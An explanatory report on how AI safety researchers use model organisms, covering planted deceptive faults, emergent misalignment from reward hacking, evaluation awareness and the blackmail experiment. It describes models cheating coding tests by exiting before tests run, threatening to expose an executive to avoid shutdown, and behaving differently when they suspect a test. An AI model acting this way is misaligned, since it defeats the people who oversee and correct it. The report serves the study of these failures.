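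Developers also can't use artificial tasks to determine how much each ability is worth. An architecture may be excellent at multi-hop retrieval and still gain little from it if the training text rarely requires it. In the 2026 results, for example, most models still failed at the simplest two-hop retrieval after training on a trillion tokens of real text. Artificial tasks measure what an architecture can learn when the data require it, but developers also need to know what it will learn from their own data.

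Standard tests have the opposite weakness, because they can miss faults that a very simple task reveals. The 2026 paper found that some architectures with a less computationally demanding form of attention scored well on standard tests but were unreliable at retrieving information from a short text.

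## Language models deliberately trained to have a fault

If a method for reading a language model's activations suggests that the model secretly favours one political party, researchers can't check the result as they could in a toy network, because nobody has a list of the model's real preferences.

Safety researchers therefore often train a fault into an ordinary language model. For example, they train it to hide a secret word or to believe something false about baking cakes. Then they test whether a method can find the fault. They call the resulting model a "model organism", a term they also use for models they select because a fault has already appeared.

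Planting faults also lets researchers study ones that are very rare or don't exist yet. Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, wrote that there was no strong empirical evidence about the failures that worried them most, in which a model tricks the people who train or use it. A model that was good at this would also pass its developers' tests, so good results can't rule out deception. They proposed starting with models they knew were deceptive because they had made them that way.

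### From existence to likelihood

One of their proposed experiments tests whether a model can behave well during training and then pursue a different goal:

1. The prompt instructs the model to tell users that it hates them, although training will reward helpful, harmless and honest answers.
2. A label marks each conversation as either training or deployment, and the prompt explains the labels.
3. The model gets a private scratchpad for its reasoning. The researchers can read it, but it doesn't affect the reward.
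4. After training, the researchers switch the label to "deployment" and see whether the hostile goal returns.

This version practically hands the fault to the model. In later versions, the researchers would give it less help. They might remove the labels, so that the model has to infer from the conversation whether it is still in training. Hubinger and colleagues treat the amount of help a model needs as a rough measure of how far away the failure is, on a scale with four levels:

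- The model can show the behaviour if researchers explicitly train or prompt it to.
- The behaviour appears under special circumstances that make it more likely.
- It appears under normal training.
- It appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it.

The first level shows only that the behaviour is possible, while the last is evidence that developers would run into it in practice. Hubinger and colleagues also planned to demonstrate the parts of a dangerous failure separately, such as a misaligned goal and an awareness of being in training, and then combine them in one model. Combining them is essential for the same reason that Kovarik and colleagues' premises must all hold at once.

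In 2024 Hubinger and another group of colleagues reported that deceptive behaviour they had trained into language models persisted through safety training. This first-level result shows that safety training can fail to remove such a fault, but not how often a model would acquire one.

Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that a planted fault may work differently inside the model from one that arises by itself, so a remedy for one might fail on the other. They suggest planting the same fault in several ways and looking for conclusions that hold in every case, much as Levins did with models in ecology.

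### Ordinary mice, knockouts and disease models

In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares this work to mouse studies in which scientists produce a disease in the laboratory to understand it. Biologists also use mice for other purposes, and AI research has a counterpart to each.

An ordinary laboratory mouse stands in for other mammals. Biologists already know a lot about mice, and because mice and humans share ancestors, they have some reason to expect similar results in people. In AI, the counterpart is a normally trained model that many groups study closely, such as one of Google's open Gemma models.

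Biologists make knockout mice by disabling a gene to find out what it does. If a mouse is white instead of brown, the gene probably helps make pigment. AI researchers do something similar when they leave out one part of a model's training, such as the part that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, and look at what changes.

Most faults that researchers deliberately train into language models are like disease models in biology, where researchers choose an illness and breed or alter mice until they get something like it. The risk is that the mice have the right symptoms but a different disease. For instance, mice bred to get cancer often develop it while young and otherwise healthy, whereas many human patients are old and have weaker immune systems.

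The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains that an animal used as a surrogate has to match its target only in the processes relevant to the study. Biologists often choose surrogates for their symptoms, not the causes. In research on schizophrenia, they may look for an animal with poor working memory without trying to reproduce the whole disorder.

Interpretability methods are used to find what inside a model produces its answers, and this can differ between two models that show the same fault equally often. Matching symptoms is therefore not enough for testing these methods, though it may be enough for AI research that studies only a model's answers.

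### What each type has to match

Francis Rhys Ward, in *Three types of model organism*, sorts model organisms by what researchers want to learn from them. Each purpose requires a different sort of fidelity:

| Type | Purpose | Example | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | To test a safety method on as hard a problem as possible | A password-locked model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password | Only the difficulty, which must be at least that of the real problem |
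| Natural | To find out whether realistic training can produce a fault | A model that becomes broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning | The training that developers actually use |
| Constructed | To learn how a system with the fault would behave | A model trained specifically to scheme | The fault itself, including its effects on other behaviour |

A password-locked model doesn't have to resemble any model a company would release, because a method that recovers an ability from a model trained to hide it will probably also work on a model that hides it less well. One reader objected that a model organism can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out. Ward replied that researchers need a good reason to believe that their test case is harder.

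They need that reason for each method separately, because a model that is a worst case for one method can be an easy case for another. For example, a model might reveal nothing under questioning even though someone could easily read its secret from its activations.

The natural example in the table comes from research on emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) explains that fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data can make it broadly misaligned, and that a survey found experts had not expected this. The researchers chose the narrow fault and discovered the broad one. A constructed model can't reveal in this way whether a fault will arise, because its makers trained for the fault directly. It can still show how a model with the fault behaves in new situations, if it sufficiently resembles a model that developed the fault naturally.

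Readers of Ward's post pointed out that the worst-case and constructed types overlap, since researchers train directly for the fault in both. The same model can serve as either. However, a model trained to scheme may be easy to catch. It would then fail as a worst case, but researchers could still use it to study how schemers behave.

### Traces of narrow training

Many planted faults are easy to read from changes in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some had learned to give harmful advice, and some played a guessing game about a secret word. One had acquired a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

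The researchers compared each model with its original version, using texts that had nothing to do with the fault:

1. They gave both versions the same 10,000 texts.
2. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations in the middle layer from those of the fine-tuned model and averaged the differences over all the texts.
3. They translated each average difference into words. They also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model was writing, which is called steering.

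Depending on the model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words from these averages were relevant to the fine-tuning data at the most informative position. The averages should contain little information about the fine-tuning if it affected a model only when the relevant subject came up. When the researchers steered the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cats and coffee.

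They then gave the results to an AI agent, which had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. With five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no information about the activations did so for only 39%.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by favouring cakes in every context. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the corresponding component from the original model. For example, if the original activation is (1, 2), the fine-tuned one is (4, 3), and the average difference points along the first axis, the replacement gives (1, 3).

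This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models. In two of them, it also improved predictions on ordinary text, as one would expect if those models had overfitted. The third model got slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing other parts of its activations had about the same effect.

Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant left little or no trace, so the readable direction seems to be an artefact of narrow training. A method that finds planted faults by reading this direction may find nothing in a model that acquired a fault during broad training. Success on these model organisms can therefore make interpretability look more advanced than it is.

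One possible remedy is to mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Adding a tenth as much web text as fine-tuning data reduced the traces substantially, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify more than the general subject of a model's fine-tuning. However, the planted beliefs sometimes became weaker too, especially in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, so some of the improvement may have come from weakening the fault itself.

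### The same quirk installed in seven ways

Researchers have to hold the strength of the fault constant to separate the two effects. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this with 61 models of about 1 billion parameters. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever military matters came up.

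Six of their seven methods add the quirk after the model's ordinary training. The researchers used example conversations, synthetic documents, or pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and tried each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. Training on such pairs is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The seventh method, integrated training, is meant to be more realistic. It uses OLMo, an open model whose developers published all its training data, including the data for a DPO stage. The researchers altered some of the DPO data to fit the quirk and then repeated that stage, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else it normally learns there.

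They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Nearly all of them came within 6 percentage points of the version with integrated training. The researchers then tried to read the quirks with several methods, including steering and two others that are important here:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
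- The logit lens feeds activations from an earlier layer directly into the model's output layer to see which words they favour.

Readability still varied widely, and the ranking of the seven methods changed from quirk to quirk. Most consistently, integrated training made quirks hard to read. Models trained this way almost always had the lowest or second-lowest score with activation oracles and steering. The Italian food quirk was an exception with the logit lens.

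Distillation made quirks even harder to identify. Szablewski and colleagues had a model with a quirk (the teacher) write answers, then trained a clean model from a different family (the student) on them. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original model organisms but only 16.3% in the students. The researchers suggest this is because the student learns from the teacher's ordinary way of answering and never sees the unnatural data that produced the quirk.

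Distilled models are harder tests, but not necessarily more realistic ones. Nobody knows how readable a natural fault of the same strength would be, so researchers can't tell whether 16% or 41% is closer to the figure for a natural fault. The lower number is still an advantage if the goal is to test a worst case.

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably help here. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk substantially harder to read in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in four. One likely reason for the contrast with Minder and colleagues' result is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirk equally strong. The two teams also used different kinds of training data, and Szablewski and colleagues found that models with the submarine quirk were harder to read when the training examples were synthetic than when they came from elsewhere.

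The variation seems to be more than noise, because retraining the cake models on the same data in a different order usually changed the scores very little. The researchers had the resources to check this for only one quirk. They also caution that all their models are small and that safety researchers care about more serious faults than quirks such as a fondness for submarines.

### Damage beyond the planted fault

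Fine-tuning can also damage parts of a model that have nothing to do with the fault. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checking three properties before using a model organism:

- **Behaviour.** The model shows the fault when it should and not otherwise. A medical model with a planted bias against older patients, for example, shouldn't give the biased answer when the patient is young.
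- **Capability.** It keeps the original model's general knowledge and still gives good answers in ordinary conversation.
- **Naturalness.** Another language model can't easily tell its written reasoning from the original's, and Minder and colleagues' method doesn't immediately reveal the fault.

They applied these checks to 80 models from Pando, a published collection of models trained to apply a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car, and to answer only yes or no. The models scored 85.7% for chat quality and 46.7% for the naturalness of their reasoning, where 100% means that the judge couldn't tell them apart from the original model. When asked to explain its decision, one model gave no reason.

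This kind of damage can distort a comparison between auditing methods. An auditor can learn little by questioning a model that no longer explains itself, so reading its activations may look more useful than it would be for a model people use. When Wang and colleagues retrained the Pando models with DPO, they recovered much of what the models had lost.

They also suggest merging the fine-tuned model with the original:

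W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁.

Here W₀ stands for the original weights, W₁ for the weights after fine-tuning, and q for a number between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.50 before fine-tuning and 0.60 after it, a q of 0.8 gives 0.58. The model has the full fault at q = 1 and is the original model at q = 0.

Merging can help because a fault often remains when only part of the weight change from fine-tuning is applied. Suppose a model picks whichever of two answers has the higher score. The biased answer scores 2 points lower than the other before fine-tuning and 3 points higher afterwards. If the scores change in proportion to the weights, which is only roughly true, the biased answer is still 2 points ahead at q = 0.8, so the model still picks it, as it does at q = 1. Side effects proportional to the change in weights would shrink by a fifth.

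Wang and colleagues tested this on models with planted biases in medical questions. One of them favoured aggressive treatment for young patients. At q = 0.8 it showed the bias about as often as without merging, but at 0.6 and below it showed the bias too rarely to meet the researchers' threshold. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% towards 97% of the original model's, and the naturalness of the reasoning rose from 91% to 100%. Researchers can't get the full gain while keeping the bias, because the highest scores came from models that had mostly lost it.

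They advise against mixing in chat data, because it made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. One chat dataset contained a lot of formatted text, and models trained on it put 11.1% of their reasoning into bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, but their goal was to remove traces from the activations, and these medical models had almost none.

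Similarity to the original model is a good check for accidental damage but a weaker measure of realism, because a model that develops a fault during ordinary training may also differ from a healthy model in many other ways. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law could apply to their scores. A researcher could choose q to improve the scores without making the fault more like a natural one.

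### Whether realistic models are harder to read

Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often makes a quirk harder to read. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the OLMo models from that study and found that the ones most like the original were easier to read with the logit lens. The lens's success correlated with general knowledge (0.76), chat quality (0.61) and the naturalness of the reasoning (0.58).

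These results seem to conflict, but the two teams measured different things:

| | Szablewski and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "realistic" | The quirk entered during a normal stage of training | The finished model resembles the original |
| Comparison | Training methods for the same quirk | Individual models with three different quirks |
| Method behind the main finding | Activation oracles and steering | The logit lens |

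Both findings could be true if narrow training has two opposite effects. It makes the quirk easier to read by pushing the activations in a constant direction that reveals the subject. It may also make the quirk harder to read by damaging the model, so that the logit lens returns more irrelevant words. Integrated training would mainly reduce the first effect, and keeping the model close to the original would reduce the second. The exception in Szablewski and colleagues' results also involved the logit lens, which fits this explanation, but neither team tested it.

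The correlation could also come from differences between the quirks. Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of the fault among models with the same quirk, but not across quirks. If the cake quirk was hard to read for some other reason and also required more damaging training, the 19 models would show a correlation even if damage had no effect on readability.

Results from Wang and colleagues' own medical models give little support to a general rule. They studied the models with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that works better in early layers. Among models with a planted racial bias, the lens revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (correlation −0.40). They stress that their evidence is correlational.

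To separate these explanations, researchers could train the same quirk into two copies of a model, one by integrated training and the other by narrow fine-tuning. They could then merge each copy towards the original by different amounts and compare pairs that show the quirk equally often. If damage hides quirks from the logit lens, a little merging should make the quirk easier to read in the narrowly trained copy, before further merging weakens the quirk.

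### Misalignment that nobody trained for

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a case of the natural type. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how the models in that study learned to cheat on coding tasks in environments that Anthropic uses for real training. In one cheat, a program exits with a success code before the tests run. The models then behaved in misaligned ways on unrelated evaluations, although nobody had rewarded them for that.

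The case is only partly natural, because the researchers helped the models cheat, either by describing the cheats in the prompt or by training the models on synthetic documents about them. On Hubinger and colleagues' scale, this is closer to special circumstances than to normal training. But Golechha and colleagues consider the case plausible, because documents about cheating could easily end up in a real model's training data. They argue that a model organism with roughly the same training history as its target should have roughly similar internal representations.

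Golechha and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and had no access to Claude's weights or the details of Anthropic's training. They repeated the experiment with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. All four models learned to use the cheats under most settings when the prompt described them, even though the prompt also prohibited them. With synthetic documents alone, only the two OLMo models learned to use them.

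The broader misalignment was much less consistent. One of the most misaligned models scored 12.8% overall for misalignment. It scored 65% on the Frame Colleague test but no more than 5.5% on each of three others, so the overall score mostly reflects a single test. A second run that differed only in its random seed scored 39% on Frame Colleague.

In two of the four models, misalignment rose after training on the synthetic documents, before the models had practised any cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported no such increase. Some of the misalignment in the open models may therefore be an artefact of how the researchers taught them about the cheats.

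The scoring also needed changes, because the original tests sometimes counted garbled or confused answers as misaligned. This mattered little for Claude but inflated the scores of smaller models. Golechha and colleagues replaced the graders with a stricter one that looks for clear signs of bad intent.

They suggest several reasons why the open models might differ from Claude. With only three cheats to learn, a model may memorise them instead of developing a general tendency to cheat. Smaller models may not associate cheating with being a bad assistant, or may have too weak a sense of who they are to draw conclusions about themselves from what they do. If either of the last two explanations is right, a more capable model with a more firmly trained character would be more likely to become misaligned in this way, and small models would be poor substitutes for it in studies of the problem.

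## When the studied system reacts to the artificial parts

The models that learned to cheat on coding tasks exploited the automatic tests, which researchers had included so they could grade thousands of programs without reading them. A scale-model car can't exploit the wind tunnel it is tested in, but a system that optimises for a score, or draws conclusions from the text it receives, can respond to any feature of its setting, including those that researchers added for convenience. These artefacts are especially troublesome because a more capable system is often better at producing them.

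### Exploiting a simulator's errors

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. An evolutionary algorithm copies a population of designs with small random changes, scores them, and breeds the next generation mainly from the highest scorers.

In work from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks to swim. His simulator first used the Euler method, which calculates movement in short time steps and ignores any change of speed within a step. The resulting errors are small enough for ordinary movements but build up in fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

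The extra energy comes from the Euler method. For example, a limb swinging on a frictionless spring should have constant energy, but the method multiplies that energy at every step by 1 + (ωh)², where h is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a limb that takes about six seconds per swing gains 1% in energy each second. A limb that swings about three times a second gains 4% at every step, so after one second it has about 50 times its initial energy.

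Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots built from small cells. Their simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, and the robots evolved to have only a few cells. During one long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the force that then pushed them out made the robots vibrate across the floor.

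Neither error mattered for most designs, so both simulators would probably have passed tests with ordinary creatures. Evolution exposed the errors because designs that exploited them scored higher.

Lehman and colleagues picked their "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. They may also be the easiest cases to notice, since a vibrating robot is obviously wrong but a creature that swims 10% too fast might go unnoticed.

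### Jakobi's minimal simulations

One remedy is a more accurate simulator, but accuracy takes computing time and no simulator is perfect. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed leaving the simulator crude and preventing robots from relying on its inaccuracies. His method has four steps:

1. Choose a set of interactions between the robot and its surroundings that is sufficient for the behaviour, and model those. Jakobi calls this the base set.
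2. Identify everything else that the simulator contains only because it has to contain something. Jakobi calls these the implementation aspects.
3. Vary the implementation aspects at random from trial to trial, so widely that a controller can succeed reliably only by ignoring them.
4. Vary the base set slightly too, so that successful controllers can tolerate errors in the model.

He tested the method with the Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. The robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on its left or right, and has to turn towards that side at a T-junction.

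Jakobi's simulator replaced the T-junction with two separate corridors. The robot's infrared sensors have a range of only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in the maze they respond as they would in a straight corridor. When the simulated robot had gone far enough down the first corridor, the program rotated it by 90 degrees and put it in the middle of the second, facing the wall. In a real maze, the opening of the first corridor would have been behind it, but in the simulator there was another wall. Jakobi made the readings from that wall unreliable by setting them high in some trials, low in some and random in others. He also varied the width of the corridors, the robot's starting direction and the length of the lit section.

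The program was about 300 lines long. Evolving a controller took around 1,000 generations, or four hours on a computer of the time, compared with more than 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi loaded one of the evolved controllers into a real Khepera, and it performed the task in all 60 trials.

The variation has to occur between trials. Each controller's score was its average over ten trials, with a bonus of 100 for each correct turn. Suppose a controller turns correctly when the wall behind it gives high readings, which happens in a third of trials, and guesses in the rest. Its average bonus is about 67, while a controller that ignores the wall and remembers the light earns 100. Noise present in every trial doesn't lower a controller's score in this way, because the controller can rely on it. In earlier experiments by Jakobi and two co-authors, some controllers evolved to use the simulator's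 extra noise and then failed on the real robot.

A second experiment suggests that a realistic setting doesn't prevent this kind of reliance. Other researchers at Sussex had evolved controllers on a real robot that had to use its camera to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square. The controllers were about 80% reliable at best and failed if somebody opened the blinds. Jakobi's simulator specified little more than the brightness range of each pixel, which was 0 to 13 for a black wall and 14 to 15 for a white shape. The way values fell within those ranges changed from trial to trial. Controllers evolved in this simulator worked in the real room even with lamps flashing overhead.

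Strevens's procedure leaves the researcher to judge which details make no difference. Jakobi instead penalises any controller that depends on the simulation's implementation aspects. But the researcher still has to find these aspects, which Jakobi admits can be subtle, and varying them too much may prevent any controller from succeeding. Sims could have varied his time step if he had suspected it was a problem. With steps of 0.001 seconds, the fast limb's energy would grow by only about half in one second, so twitching would have been much less useful in those trials.

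### Domain randomization

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied a similar idea to robot vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. They reasoned that if the simulated images were varied enough, the real world might look to the network like just another variation. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurate enough for a robot to grasp things in a cluttered scene.

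Domain randomization became popular in robotics, usually in a less radical form than Jakobi's. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that engineers typically start with a simulator close to the real environment, calibrate it against the physical system, and only then randomize it. This helps ensure that the real world falls within the range of variation.

Engineers also often give the controller a memory. A robot hand can then work out from its first few movements how heavy or slippery an object is, and adjust its grip. It is now inferring which setting it is in, rather than ignoring the differences between settings. This is useful in a robot but a problem in an experiment meant to show how a system behaves elsewhere.

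### From playing dead to evaluation awareness

Lehman and colleagues describe evolved programs that behaved differently during a test. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. To keep mutations from speeding up replication, his system measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

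Replication rates rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria then matched the test inputs to the ordinary ones, which only partly solved the problem. He eventually solved it by tracking replication in the organisms' normal environment.

The organisms did not need a concept of a test, because selection had favoured those that responded to the inputs in this way. A language model can do something similar within one conversation by inferring from the text that a scenario is staged. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, meaning ordinary use. The paper separates this capability from a model's propensity to consider whether it is in a test and to act on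 its conclusion.

If a model reacts to the artificial parts of a study, this could distort the result in either direction. The model may behave better because it infers that someone is checking, or worse because it infers that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

### The blackmail experiment

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues published a study with Anthropic of what they called agentic misalignment. They gave language models control of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 made this threat much more often in runs where it stated that the situation was real than in runs where it stated that the situation was a test.

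This does not show that the belief affected the behaviour, because the researchers did not assign the beliefs. The model produced both the statement and the decision, so runs in which it was already likely to show restraint may also have been more likely to include a remark about tests.

Suppose other factors determine whether the model blackmails, and it does so in 100 of 200 runs. It calls the scenario a test in 60 of the 100 runs without blackmail and 10 of the 100 with it, and calls it real in the rest. The blackmail rate is then 14% when the model calls the scenario a test and 69% when it calls it real, even though the statement has no effect on the decision.

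Researchers can get better evidence by changing the belief themselves. Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) describes an experiment that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, ran with OpenAI. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks. Anthropic also weakened some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features, including one associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

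The first experiment is more convincing than the second. A feature that responds to suspicious content may also help a model notice that a request is wrong, so weakening it could increase misbehaviour without changing whether the model believes it is being tested. Hobbhahn acknowledges that questions about causality remain. Removing the visible remarks also had only a partial effect, perhaps because a model can still recognise a test without them.

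*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) returned to the blackmail scenario and told the model that the deployment was real. The model was a specially trained version of Qwen, an open model, with 27 billion parameters. It blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs without the statement and in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 with it, depending on where in the prompt the statement appeared. Chance could easily explain each difference from 13.

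However, this model had called the scenario a test in only about 5 of 120 runs to begin with. Even if the statement had changed all five of those runs to blackmail, the total would have risen only from 13 to 18. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models that suspect a test more often.

### How well models recognise tests

Models have begun to mention tests more often. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of an experimental reinforcement learning run. Hobbhahn thinks training for capability probably caused the increase, since the model had also begun to reason about how its work would be graded. In a separate experiment, researchers trained a model to behave well after removing examples that mentioned tests, and its evaluation awareness still increased.

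Such rates depend heavily on the test. Hobbhahn recalls Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioning tests in 1 or 2% of cases, but Li and colleagues cite an Apollo report that found such remarks in up to a third of runs testing for scheming.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in six open models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one describing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, to find a direction in each model's activations that separated the two. They then used that direction to classify prompts from real users and from a benchmark.

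At each model's best layer, a randomly chosen real prompt scored as more deployment-like than a randomly chosen benchmark prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no awareness of being tested, and the prompts that scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to lead to a remark about tests. The direction is only a rough indicator, because at several layers the benchmark prompt scored as more deployment-like more than half the time. Still, it seems to be connected to what the models write, since most of the models the researchers tried mentioned tests more often when their activations were pushed towards the evaluation side.

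Li and colleagues showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked them directly where each had come from. Depending on the model, a random evaluation transcript was rated as more test-like than a random ordinary one 76% to 89% of the time, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. In the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, the newest model did best.

This measurement had its own artefact. All the models tended to rate ordinary transcripts written by Claude as less test-like than those written by GPT or Gemini. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. If a researcher took ordinary transcripts mostly from Claude, every model would look better at spotting tests. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this.

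The percentages also don't reflect how rare tests may be. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests but also 20% of ordinary conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, only about 0.4% of the flagged conversations are tests. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would also behave well in a fifth of its ordinary conversations.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object that classifying a transcript is different from knowing that one is in a test. They point out that a network that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. The analogy is slightly off for language models, which receive their own conversations as text, much like the transcripts they classify. Still, a model that can recognize a test when asked doesn't necessarily consider whether it is in one when nobody asks.

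Asking a model during a test whether it is being evaluated can also make it suspect that it is. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) studied whether AI agents would help conceal crimes, and asked some models whether they were in an evaluation. In 7 of 10 runs GPT 5.2 said it was, and in the other three it was unsure. Transcripts showed that models had treated the question as a sign of an evaluation, so it's unclear whether the same models had suspected anything in the original experiment.

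### Making tests believable

Evaluators now spend time making scenarios believable to the model. Hobbhahn reports that accurate details can make a scenario less believable, because models hold false beliefs about the world. Some are confused about the date. One of OpenAI's o4-mini models rejected what a scenario said about its successor because it expected the next model to be GPT-5, so Apollo had to change the set-up. A test may therefore have to match what the model expects, even where that differs from reality.

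A scenario that is believable to one model may not be to another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model may interpret a staged context as genuine or as an instruction to play along. If the model is playing along, a false statement may be part of a role rather than a lie.

Jakobi's method suggests randomising the incidental details of a scenario, such as the company, the names and the style of the emails. This would keep one odd detail from determining the result, but measuring a finished language model doesn't change which features it relies on. Jakobi selected the Khepera's controllers over many trials, which eliminated those that relied on the wrong features. If an evaluator trained the model on the scenarios to get the same effect, the scenarios would no longer be an independent test.

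The method also requires that the varied features have nothing in common across trials. Every version of the blackmail scenario has to contain a secret, a threat to the model and an opportunity to connect them. That combination is probably rare in ordinary email, so it may make the model suspect a test. The researcher can't vary it without removing the temptation under study.

Ofria solved this by measuring the organisms where they normally lived. Developers can similarly examine how people really use a model, but they may wait a long time for a rare situation and can't arrange a real blackmail to see what happens.

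These difficulties already affect safety assessments. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that evaluation awareness has influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested. Hobbhahn worries that any attempt to reduce this awareness could merely hide it, leaving evaluators worse off.

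### What a contrived scenario can prove

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Herb Terrace hoped his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn sign language. When he went through the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

They think elaborate scenarios can prompt language models in a similar way. The blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as its designers acknowledged. Summerfield and colleagues think the experiment shows that models can produce such behaviour but reveals little about how prone they are to it or how common it would be in the real world.

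Defenders can reply that an existence proof doesn't need a typical scenario. Summerfield and colleagues quote researchers who called their experiment an existence proof after a model acting as a stock trader concealed its insider trading. Those researchers explicitly drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was. The same logic applies to Baird's counterexample, which isn't weakened by being artificial.

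This answers the complaint that the scenario is untypical, but it doesn't settle what the experiment showed to exist. The weights in Baird's example diverge under any interpretation, whereas a model that blackmails a fictional executive may be pursuing its own survival or continuing a story that seems to call for blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a model to an actor, whose conduct on stage doesn't predict how he behaves elsewhere. The difference may not matter to the person who receives the threat, since a model that treats a real mailbox as part of a story can still send a real email. But it matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to predict when the behaviour will occur or prevent it.

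Control conditions could help separate these interpretations. Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers tell some models both to solve as many problems as possible and to shut down, then describe any wavering as resistance to shutdown. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless cover story, in which a model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers just as often, the shutdown result may reflect contradictory instructions rather than a drive to survive.

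A researcher could test the blackmail scenario in the same way by keeping the goal and the pressure but making the only way out a trivial breach of the rules, such as sending an email in the wrong format. If models broke that rule about as often as they resorted to blackmail, they would probably be taking whatever way out the scenario offered, with little regard for the harm. If they broke it much more often, the harm of blackmail would seem to sometimes, but not always, deter them.

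## Measuring whether a result transfers

Control conditions help researchers work out what they have observed in a simplified setting. Researchers need separate evidence that the same thing happens in the target system, unless they have proved that the two are equivalent. They learn less from a positive result if the setting was likely to produce it anyway.

### What a positive result is worth

This example and its numbers were invented for this report. A researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of robot will exploit flawed rewards, and tests the idea in a gridworld. If the robots do have this fault, the gridworld will show exploitation 90% of the time. If they don't, it will still show exploitation 60% of the time, because flawed rewards are so easy to exploit there.

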